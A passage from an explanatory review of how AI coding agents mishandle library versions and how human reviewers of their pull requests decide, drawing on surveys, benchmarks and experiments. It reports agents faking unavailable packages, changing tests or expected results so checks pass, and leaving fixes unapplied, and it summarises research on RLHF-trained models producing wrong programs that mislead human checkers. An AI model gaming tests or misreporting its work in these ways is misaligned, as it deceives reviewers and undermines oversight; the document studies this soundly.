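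Luo and colleagues had two language models label the 1,262 failed runs, and a run could get more than one label. In 36.5%, the agent had updated some of the affected code and missed the rest. In 31.5%, the code ran but behaved incorrectly, and in 28.6% the agent had misdiagnosed the problem. The two models agreed only moderately, so these percentages are rough.

The hidden tests can be strict. In one case, a Go library for GitLab, a code-hosting site, had changed its ID numbers from `int` to `int64`. Two agents changed part of the project but left a helper function that converted the numbers back to `int`, so the test failed because the types differed. The program might well have worked anyway, since both types hold the same range of numbers on most modern machines.

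Another task involved a more serious mismatch. After an upgrade of the database query engine Gremlin, adding one to the largest possible whole number began to cause an overflow error. No function names had changed, so an agent could get the project to compile and still miss the new behaviour.

### Where each error surfaces

The table shows what happens to the errors from the example pull request at each stage between the manifest and a running program. It applies to projects that go through every stage, although many Python projects don't use a type checker.

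| Error | Resolver | Installation | Type check | Tests | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented package, name unregistered | Stops here | – | – | – | – |
| Invented package, name registered by an attacker | Passes | Attacker's code may run | May report a missing function | Attacker's code runs on import | Attacker's code runs on import |
| Invented version | Stops here | – | – | – | – |
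| Outdated or vulnerable version | Passes | Usually passes | Passes if the code suits the version | Pass if the code suits the version | Known flaws remain until someone upgrades |
| Mismatch: removed or invented function, renamed parameter | Passes | Passes | Usually stops here | Stop it if they run the line | Program fails when it reaches the line |
| Mismatch: changed default or behaviour | Passes | Passes | Usually passes | Stop it only if they check the result | Wrong results |

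An old version may fail to install if it doesn't support the machine's version of Python, as Wang and colleagues found in PinTrace.

In Java, Go and Rust, the compiler checks function calls before the program can run, so a call to a removed function normally breaks the build. Python leaves this check to an optional type checker, which can miss a call if it can't work out what kind of object the code is using. Neither a compiler nor a type checker can detect that a function now returns microseconds instead of nanoseconds.

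Errors can reach production even in projects with good tests. Luo and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from Spotify about an automated library upgrade that passed the company's safety checks, then failed after deployment and affected users.

### Whether a failed installation makes invented versions harmless

When an agent tries to install the manifest, invented versions are largely harmless, as the table seems to suggest. The resolver rejects them before any code runs, the error appears within seconds, and pip's message normally lists the versions that do exist.

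Sometimes nobody installs the dependencies listed in a manifest before the merge. CI runs only the commands in its workflow files, and a repository can have several manifests, such as one for the main program, one for building the documentation and one for a script that somebody runs at the end of the year. Installation commands may also appear in a README or in a workflow that runs only when the project publishes a release. An invented version in one of these places can pass review and CI, then block a release or an urgent repair months later.

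The other problem is what replaces the invented version. An agent that gets an error for `opencv-python==4.8.0` could change the line in several ways:

- `opencv-python==4.8.0.76` pins a real release from 2023.
- `opencv-python>=4.8.0` allows any later release, including ones with breaking changes.
- `opencv-python` leaves the choice to the resolver.
- `opencv-python-headless` is a different package that also imports as `cv2` but can't open windows on the screen.

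All four may be reasonable, but the first could cause further trouble. The OpenCV team built its 2023 releases for NumPy 1, and a new installation normally brings in NumPy 2, so `import cv2` will probably fail. The agent might fix that by adding `numpy<2`. The project would then be stuck on NumPy 1 because a model had left two digits off an OpenCV version number. The reviewer would see two plausible lines and no sign of the error behind them.

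An invented version number is a small risk in itself, and how it gets fixed deserves more attention than the original mistake. Leaving out the number or looking up the current release is usually safer than substituting the closest real version.

### Tests that replace the library with a stand-in

Tests often replace a library with a stand-in, or mock, so that they don't need a network connection or a large data file. A mock can hide a version mismatch, as in this example:

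```
from unittest.mock import Mock

def tidy(table):
    return table.applymap(str.strip)

def test_tidy():
    table = Mock()
    tidy(table)
    table.applymap.assert_called_once()
```

The test passes under every version of pandas, because a plain `Mock` accepts a call to any function name. With a real table, `tidy` fails under pandas 3, which no longer has `applymap`. Python can build a mock that accepts only the functions of the installed library. Such a mock would catch the removed function but not a changed default, because it doesn't run the library's code.

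The risk is greater when an agent writes both the code and the test. If it writes code for an old API, it will probably build the mock to match, so the test can pass even though neither the code nor the mock matches the library version in use.

In a related case from DEPBENCH, a project moved from version 3 to version 4 of OpenAI's JavaScript library. The new version changed how a program creates a client and requests an answer, so the developers had to rewrite both their code and their mock of the library. A mock that still imitated version 3 would have accepted the old calls.

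### Repairs that the diff doesn't explain

Agents often need to make such repairs. *HerAgent* (2026) examines failures that occur when agents set up projects, and 63.1% of the classified failures involved missing or conflicting packages. Most repairs are probably sound. The ones that mislead a reviewer remove the error without solving the problem, for instance by loosening a version pin, swapping a package or writing a fake one.

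In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a project report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) studied fake packages using small repositories that needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get. One package was on a company server the agent couldn't reach, and another required a security certificate it didn't have. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute for the package or changed the tests.

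With no special instructions, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each got the tests to pass in all 16 runs. Matter then tried several remedies. The table shows how many of 16 runs still passed the tests (lower is better).

| Remedy | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A written policy against gaming tests | 16 | 16 |
| Policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
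| Policy that also forbids substitute packages, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule in the prompt against substitutes | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule and reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

A general policy had little effect on Qwen until it named the forbidden behaviour. But in an earlier test with another harness, SetupX, agents given such a direct rule still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs. One agent cited the rule, then called its fake package "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

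These results don't show how often agents fake packages in normal work, because Matter designed the repositories so that an honest setup was impossible and used only two of them for the table. In a third repository, where setup was possible, the agents succeeded every time without faking anything. SetupX also recovered missing components in three real projects when it could find them in public sources. In a fourth project, a test needed an unavailable secret key, so SetupX invented one and changed the test's expected result to match.

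An agent can't install a package it has invented either, and in that case writing a substitute can be the right fix. If the agent in the example pull request deletes the invented package and writes its own `sharpen` function, the reviewer can read and test it. A substitute for a real payment or security library is far more dangerous, because the tests may pass even though the program no longer does what the real library did.

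If an agent installs a fake package only on its own machine, CI will fail because it runs on a fresh machine that doesn't have the package. But CI can pass if the agent adds the package to the repository, and the diff will show it as an ordinary new file.

In DEPBENCH, where an honest solution existed, such shortcuts were less common. Among the failed runs, 12% kept the old library or never really upgraded it, and about 6% weakened or bypassed tests. Weakening the tests couldn't help an agent because the researchers graded its work with hidden tests. A normal project has no hidden tests, so the same change could make CI pass.

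*VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark in which agents replace vulnerable packages, found failures that are easier to miss. Claude Code sometimes didn't save its package changes to the project, so the fix applied only in its own session. In another case, the fixed release of the `filelock` package needed Python 3.10. The agent applied the fix only for newer versions of Python, so the project's own Python version still got the vulnerable release. Of 30 Claude Code attempts that failed the benchmark's strict check on dependencies, 19 passed every other check.

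None of these studies measures how often agents in real projects loosen a version pin or swap a package to clear an installation error, and there may be no published figure. These changes would be hard to count from pull requests alone, because the failed installation usually appears only in the agent's command log, which reviewers don't normally receive with the diff.

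## How reviewers decide to approve

Reviewers often don't have time to fully understand an agent's pull request. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% of them agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approve agent code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

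Reviewers who don't fully understand a change rely on signs that it is probably sound, such as passing tests, a small diff, a clear description and an author with a good record, or on the belief that somebody else has checked it. These can be useful for judging code in general, but they give little evidence about whether a library version is a good choice.

### Signs that a change is probably sound

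The most detailed evidence comes from *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. They answered the same questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI (below, "human" and "AI" pull requests). About half the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI pull requests. A companion paper on the same survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), covers what reviewers want to see before they start reviewing.

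The most common requirement for starting to review an AI pull request, shared by two thirds of respondents, is that the tests or CI pass. But only 24% said that tests of the risky behaviour are what usually convinces them to approve one, compared with 41% for human pull requests. Some explained that AI-written tests can be shallow or miss the behaviour that matters. This caution is justified in the example pull request, where the tests pass unless one of them includes a negative stock figure.

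Size affects the initial trust of 58% of respondents for AI pull requests and 45% for human ones, and 51% postpone or skip very large AI pull requests that haven't been split up. Using size this way is a sensible way to limit work, but a small diff can still carry a large risk. For example, the single line `requests==2.31.0` determines which version of Requests the whole project uses.

A vague, generic description is the most common reason to postpone an AI pull request, chosen by 65% of respondents. But few respondents approve mainly because of a good explanation, 16% for human pull requests and 9% for AI ones. An agent might describe the example script as setting negative stock to zero, which it does under pandas 2. The description would match the code, but both would be wrong for the version that gets installed.

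When reviewing pull requests written by people, 78% of respondents consider the author's track record. An agent has no comparable record with the project, so for agent-written pull requests, 58% consider the expertise of the person who prompted the agent and 32% consider the tool's reputation. The prompter's expertise is a weaker guide to the choice of libraries, because an expert who accepts a generated manifest may not have considered the versions it lists.

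Finally, a reviewer may rely on somebody else's check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 21% of developers said they relied on another developer to review agent code, and 12% on another AI tool. The other developer may assume that the person who ran the agent has already examined the code. If each relies on the other, nobody looks up the library version. To address this, one respondent in Rahman and colleagues' study asks "who reviewed the generated code and whether they tested it".

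### Higher standards for AI pull requests

The table compares the same respondents' answers for human and AI pull requests. For the rows on doubt, they imagined a change with one part that was probably correct but that they couldn't verify in time.

| Answer | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
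| Enough to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Enough to approve: I can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| In doubt: block until resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| In doubt: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| In doubt: ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| In doubt: approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Unclear ownership is a main reason to stop reviewing | 14.6% | 29.3% |

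When asked directly, 61% of respondents said they need more evidence to approve an AI pull request than a human one, 28% said they need about the same amount, and 11% said they need less. Distrust was common, but 35% trusted AI pull requests at least as much as human ones.

The technical reasons for stopping a review hardly differed between human and AI pull requests, but reasons related to ownership did. Missing or weak tests, for example, would stop 48% of respondents with a human pull request and 47% with an AI one. Rahman and colleagues also asked what information reviewers would most like to receive in advance. The share choosing a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16% for human pull requests to 34% for AI ones, while the share choosing a named maintenance owner stayed at about 13%. So reviewers seem to want more than a name; they want a person who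 understands the change and can answer questions about it.

More than half of respondents said that their own reasoning is what convinces them to approve AI code. Reasoning is a weak defence against a version mismatch, because a reviewer who learned pandas 2 can work through every case of the stock-figure line correctly and still get the wrong answer for pandas 3. The answers about doubt have a similar limit, because a reviewer can block a questionable line only after noticing the problem.

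Some reviewers know about the problem. One respondent now runs AI changes locally because they often pass CI but fail on edge cases or use "APIs that do not exist". Others ask for API-version checks as part of the evidence. Respondents also reported more hands-on checking of complicated logic in AI pull requests: 65% run or inspect tests, compared with 52% for human pull requests, and 21% rewrite part of the logic themselves, compared with 11%. However, 46% work through the code in their heads, compared with 56% for human pull requests, which seems inconsistent with the greater weight they put on their own reasoning.

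The size of all these differences is uncertain. The question about human pull requests always came before the one about AI pull requests, on the same page, which may have encouraged respondents to exaggerate the contrast. Some options also differed in wording. For example, respondents rated the author's explanation for human pull requests, but the prompter's explanation or the description for AI ones.

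### Which changes reviewers let through

The companion paper reports how willing reviewers are to accept different kinds of change without further explanation once CI has passed. The table gives the share of reviewers who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
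| Restructuring that should not change behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Concurrent code | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest fall, from 52% to 20%, is for restructuring. It is also the most relevant here, because reviewers are reluctant to believe that behaviour stays the same just because CI passes, and the same doubt applies to library upgrades. Rahman and colleagues treat the differences they found as upper limits because the AI version of the question mentioned additional *human* explanation.

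Package changes aren't among the eight types, so the acceptance rate for a new version pin or range depends on how the reviewer classifies it. A reviewer who sees an edit to `requirements.txt` as cleanup will probably approve it, while one who sees it as a security matter will probably ask questions. The type of change affects acceptance much more than whether a person or an AI wrote it. Treating dependency changes as security-sensitive could therefore do more than general distrust of AI code.

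### Approving what the agent does

Developers who work with an agent also approve its actions, such as running a command, before any pull request exists. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven types of action without looking closely. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approve at least one of these types without looking closely.

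The figure for the other developers was 67%, which was not significantly different from the 61% statistically. This suggests that you can't infer much about how a person handles approval requests from the fact that they review code carefully. The 61% also includes anyone who is lax about even one of the seven types. For individual types, the share of all respondents who were lax ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external APIs or connected tools.

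The paper's text names five of the types: access to personal or confidential data, changes to deployment or production settings, destructive or privileged commands, and the two just mentioned. Installing packages is not among them, so the 61% shouldn't be quoted as a figure for it. Some respondents may have counted an installation as internet access, since it downloads files from a registry.

How developers approve packages still matters, because a malicious package can run its code before a colleague reads the manifest. Only 20% of the developers log or audit their agents' actions, so a colleague often couldn't check afterwards what an agent installed or removed.

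Developers who knew about the risks of agents weren't more cautious. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who inspect diffs were more careful about four of the action types. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, whereas to judge an approval request they have to predict what a command will do.

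### How often people review agents' pull requests

Repository records show only the reviewer actions that left a trace. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) uses AIDev, the collection of agent pull requests used in several studies from the earlier sections. The paper first examines all agent pull requests to projects with at least 100 stars, then compares agent and human pull requests within the same projects.

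| | Agent, all projects | Agent, same projects | Human, same projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Direct review comments by people, per pull request | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, agents' work went without a recorded review slightly less often than people's did, and human reviewers took part about equally often. The overall figure of 61% without a recorded review must therefore come largely from other projects. That figure also includes pull requests that nobody merged, and the researchers counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if somebody had read and silently approved it. For these reasons, the 61% doesn't show that people approve agents'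 code without checking it.

In the same projects, human pull requests got about 70% more direct review comments from people than agent pull requests. About a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human work. Even the direct comments include remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me), so not all of them show that somebody examined the code.

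More recent records suggest that unreviewed merges have become much rarer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed merged pull requests over time in a different collection. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to around 14%, about the same as for human pull requests.

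It is less clear whether these reviews are independent. In 40% of the agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had run the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 22%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. The developer did not write the code and may read it more objectively than its author would, but also chose the task and wants it finished.

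### What happens in review conversations

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Only 6,519 of these conversations began with a person reviewing an agent's code. The researchers identified agents by the account that opened the pull request, so code that a developer generated with AI and submitted under her own name counted as human-written.

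Conversations about agents' code had 11.8% more comments, but this may not reflect closer scrutiny. Agents reply to most comments, so a conversation can grow without anyone examining the code more carefully. In an example from the study, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes to a separate pull request, and the agent offered to do it. When the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one, and the conversation went on for another dozen messages.

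Reviewers also asked fewer questions about agents' code. Requests to explain the purpose or design of a change made up 31% of first comments on human code and 17% on agents' code. Reviewers more often told the agent what to change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness (33% of comments, compared with 12% for human code). Asking fewer questions may matter for library versions, because "Why this version?" can quickly reveal whether the author had a good reason for pinning an old one. An agent can answer too, but its explanation may be no more reliable than its choice of version.

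Every conversation in the study starts with a comment on a line, so the study can't show how often reviewers approve without commenting. It leaves out lines that nobody questioned, and reviewers usually don't question a plausible version number.

### Whether reviewers grow less careful

Reviewers seem to approve agents' work more readily as they gain experience with it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The approval rate for human pull requests in the same projects fell over those months.

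The researchers think the best explanation for this is habituation, in which people inspect less closely after many good experiences. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would have the same effect, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults approves more and comments less. The companies behind the agents updated them during the period, and the study did not measure code quality. Reviewers who also assigned the agents' tasks may have learned which tasks the agents handle well.

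A follow-up on the same data weakens the case for habituation. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) analysed the wording of 10,104 comments, expecting them to become vaguer as reviewers gained experience. Reviewers commented less often, but their comments showed no clear decline in vocabulary, technical detail or concrete requests, and the average length stayed at about 18 words.

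Agarwal and colleagues contrast this apparent loosening with their own finding that review has become more common. The two findings are compatible, because more pull requests could be getting reviewed while regular reviewers approve them more readily. The periods studied also barely overlap.

### Why stated caution and recorded behaviour differ

In the survey, 44% of respondents said they would block an AI pull request when in doubt. In the records that Yu, Jia and colleagues studied, formal requests for changes made up 11% of people's earliest reviews of agents' work and 6% of their latest. These figures are compatible because the survey question covered only cases of unresolved doubt, while the records include every review. A reviewer can also hold up a change without formally requesting changes, by leaving a comment and not approving it.

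The surveys and the records also cover different people. Rahman and colleagues invited developers who had posted review comments or contributed to active open-source projects, and they also advertised on LinkedIn. Someone who merges an agent's work without commenting is unlikely to appear in such a sample, but their pull requests are in the records. Most of the records are from 2025, whereas the surveys describe more recent habits.

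Respondents also knew they were answering about AI code. In practice, a colleague's pull request may contain unlabelled generated code, and the reviewer will apply the standards for human work. Even a label may matter less than people expect. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on whether 385 developers accepted it.

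Time pressure probably also explains part of the gap. Blocking a change in a real project delays a colleague, which people answering a questionnaire don't have to worry about. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who more readily admitted approving code they didn't fully understand also felt more pressure to keep up with others, although the link was weak.

The surveys are therefore decent evidence that reviewers are warier when they know AI wrote the code and something bothers them. The records contain little evidence that this wariness makes them inspect every line more closely, which they would need to do to catch a plausible but outdated library version.

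### Disclosure and responsibility for generated code

Many open-source projects now have rules for AI-written contributions. Hora and Robbes analysed 118 such policies from the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026). Citing that study, Rahman and colleagues report that 78% of the policies allow AI-assisted contributions and 74% require human involvement.

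Hora and Robbes count 51% of the policies as requiring disclosure, but the rules vary in strength:

- ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, says contributors "must clearly disclose" the use of AI to generate a pull request.
- Electron, a framework for desktop applications, merely encourages disclosure, through an "Assisted-By" line in the commit message. The researchers still list it as an example of required disclosure.
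- Cypress, a testing tool, neither restricts AI use nor requires disclosure.

A larger study, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), found 281 policies, mostly among the 2,000 most popular repositories, and 49% of them required disclosure. Projects had no shared convention for what contributors should disclose. Even a brief notice helps a little, because the reviewer then knows that a model may have written the library version numbers from memory. It would help more if contributors also stated whether the agent had looked them up.

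Other rules make a person responsible for the code. Under the policy of the terminal program Ghostty, the human involved "must fully understand all code". This shifts the burden of understanding the code from the reviewer to the contributor, who is usually better able to carry it. But a reviewer can't easily verify that someone understands a change, and half the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey admit to approving code that wouldn't meet this standard.

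Reviewers apply similar conditions informally. Before reviewing an AI pull request, 42% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents look for evidence that a known person will maintain it, and 32% look for an explicit statement of ownership. When asked what rules their teams should have, a third of those who gave a usable answer wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for undoing a database migration. A team could likewise ask for the reason for each new dependency and the source of its version number.

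### Limits on submissions and extra sign-off

Projects also restrict the number of pull requests that reach reviewers. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents said that the number needing review had grown since AI pull requests became common. Some proposed limiting how many pull requests a contributor may have open, or requiring contributors to discuss an issue before sending code. In the policies that Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli studied, the most common measures against low-quality AI contributions were closing pull requests quickly, banning users and forbidding fully autonomous agents.

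Such limits protect reviewers' time, which may improve the remaining reviews, but they can also shut out useful newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors fell 18% below its estimated level without AI contributions. The study measured the wider effects of those contributions, so it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to defensive rules.

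Teams can also require additional human review for high-risk changes, as half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they do. A strict version is sign-off by a senior engineer, which makes an experienced person responsible for the decision. She may recognise Requests 2.31.0 as an old release, but she sees the same diff as the first reviewer, and an edit to a manifest won't reach her unless the team classes new dependencies as high-risk.

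The evidence that these rules improve code is weak. According to Rahman and colleagues, a study by Chen and colleagues found that projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion in reviews. Rahman and colleagues also mention differences in code quality, but don't say whether it was better or worse. These are associations, and a project that writes a policy may already have had more careful reviewers.

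## What reviewers catch and miss in experiments

Surveys and repository records show how reviewers decide, but rarely whether they decide correctly, because nobody knows exactly which of the approved changes were faulty. In an experiment, researchers can give people code with known faults and count how many of the faults they catch.

### Labels and complexity

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a code change that included a proposed revision, which they could accept or reject. The revision was correct or incorrect, the code was simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

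Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and the effect of complexity did not clearly depend on it. A very large label effect would probably have shown up among 385 people, but smaller effects remain possible.

The complexity result is hard to apply to library versions, because a version pin is simple code. Complex code elsewhere in the pull request might distract reviewers from the manifest, though this is a guess.

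Two smaller studies did find that knowing where code came from affected how people reviewed it. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they were labeled as machine-written. The supposed author was an automated repair tool that predated language models.

In the other study, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues gave 28 participants, mostly students, three small Java projects containing code from GitHub Copilot. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make a total of 12 mistakes. In a program for managing a zoo, for example, the code for creating a lion gave it feathers. The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its origin.

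The informed group fixed 58% of the bugs and the other group fixed 45%. The informed group did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. Its members also reported more effort. Of the 14 people in the other group, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised a model had written the code.

This is modest evidence that disclosure helps. The difference in bugs fixed barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.042) and was one of many comparisons. Twelve participants had just finished an introductory Java course, and 20 had never used Copilot.

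Tang's and Singh's results are compatible because the tasks differed. Participants repairing code had 20 minutes per project and could use information about the code's origin to decide where to search. Those accepting or rejecting a single revision had less use for that information. Developers in 2026 may also expect any code to be partly AI-written, regardless of its label.

### Judging tests that a model wrote

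A reviewer who can't get through all of an agent's code may read its tests instead, but this helps only if she can recognise a wrong test. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Brun and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. Each participant saw ten short functions with descriptions and judged whether a model-written assertion for each was correct. About half of the assertions were wrong.

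| Assertion and judgment | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 74% | 103 seconds |
| Correct, rejected | 26% | 108 seconds |
| Incorrect, accepted | 51% | 97 seconds |
| Incorrect, rejected | 49% | 123 seconds |

Participants accepted correct assertions more often than incorrect ones, so they weren't just guessing, but they were poor at screening out errors. If one assertion in ten were wrong, reviewers with these rates would reject a quarter of the correct assertions, and about 7% of the ones they accepted would still be wrong, down from 10% without review. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and programming experience made no measurable difference to accuracy.

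The hardest case involved a function that returns the values two lists have in common, listing each value once. The wrong assertion looked reasonable but kept duplicates from the first list. If that list contained the number 1 twice, the assertion failed even though the function's answer was correct. Only 10% of participants recognised the assertion as wrong, while 92% recognised the correct version as correct.

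A short explanation beside each assertion made no overall difference, although the researchers had predicted it would help. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion checked led to lower accuracy than exact ones. They also raised average confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 with no explanation.

In a follow-up, ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They did well on assertions they could compare with the function's description piece by piece. In 12 of the 50 cases they relied partly on intuition, and they were wrong in seven of those.

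The assertions in the experiment came from GPT-3.5, an old model, and concerned single short functions. A newer model might make mistakes that are easier or harder to see. The researchers had planned to study explanations and noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions only during the analysis, but the gap is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Reviewers may also judge code partly by how it reads. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) analysed 306 explanations that participants gave for accepting or rejecting a change. Readability was the most prominent reason for both decisions, and only 3.4% of the explanations mentioned the AI's involvement. Readability doesn't show whether a pinned library version exists.

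Rahman and colleagues summarise the best-known early experiment on misplaced confidence, in which Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The assistants of that time were far weaker than today's agents, so the result is mainly of historical interest, though its lesson about confidence fits the newer findings on assertions.

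### Whether training makes wrong programs more convincing

Some errors may be hard to spot because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training favours answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook certain errors, training can favour answers that contain them.

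Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming puzzles. For the puzzles, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write their own tests. They didn't know whether a program came from the model before or after the extra training.

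The training hardly improved the programs, but the students approved them 14 percentage points more often. On puzzles that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students approved 30% of its programs from before training and 48% of those from after. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the later programs, although they spent slightly more time on them.

After training, the wrong programs were often more tangled, with fewer helper functions. Students who couldn't follow the logic ran tests instead, and some wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a student wrote. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test.

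The programming part of the study by Wen and colleagues used no human ratings in training, although they describe the method as RLHF. There were too few ratings to train on, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its puzzle. They had noticed that people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. When they rewarded programs for passing the full set of tests instead, the programs improved and misled people far less often. The programming result is best understood as a warning about training on weak tests.

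By the same reasoning, such training might help models improve faster at avoiding invented library versions than outdated ones, though the study did not test library choices. An invented version stops the installation, so the program fails its tests and earns no reward. An outdated version such as Requests 2.31.0 installs and works, so tests of the program's output don't reward the model for choosing a newer release.

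Later work weakened the study's broader claim. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the original code cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that assigned the rewards didn't see the texts at all. Training therefore rewarded sounding right much more than being right. After the researchers fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy on the questions from 49% to 72%.

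They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their data don't fully support this. When they cut the texts short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising rewards and falling accuracy did not return. The choice of model or another change must also have mattered.

The programming result is less affected. The original code also cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from the original researchers, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming effect. They didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues reply that cutting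 off long inputs is common in practice, and they stand by their conclusion.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern outside programming. RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction with a model's answers and also increased misleading language, such as unverified claims. Together, these studies make it plausible that training can produce convincing errors, but they don't estimate how often current coding agents make them.

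### Whether relying on AI weakens understanding

Reviewers may also get worse at finding faults if AI does the work they would have learned from. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of the research, concludes that AI reliably improves people's performance while they have access to it. Its effect on their learning is less certain, because the largest datasets on AI use, with millions of observations, mostly don't measure learning, and the experiments that do have at most about a thousand participants.

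*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking for simulated AI help, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final phase, and the researchers suggest this was especially so when the help replaced their own reasoning. But participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their learning.

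Evidence from programmers is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Stronger signs were associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a larger shift towards AI-like practice was even associated with better results without AI.

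This doesn't mean that AI improved the elite contestants. The contests don't allow AI, so people who had let it replace their practice were less likely to qualify. The researchers think some people use AI to support their practice while others use it to avoid practicing, and that the qualifying rounds select the first group.

Neither study tested code review, but understanding a library helps reviewers catch some version errors. A programmer who has worked through the change to pandas 3 is more likely to notice the faulty stock-figure line in the example pull request than one who has always let an agent write the pandas code. Understanding helps much less with a wrong version number, because even an OpenCV expert has little reason to remember the full version numbers of old packages.

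### Faults found by reasoning and faults found by lookup

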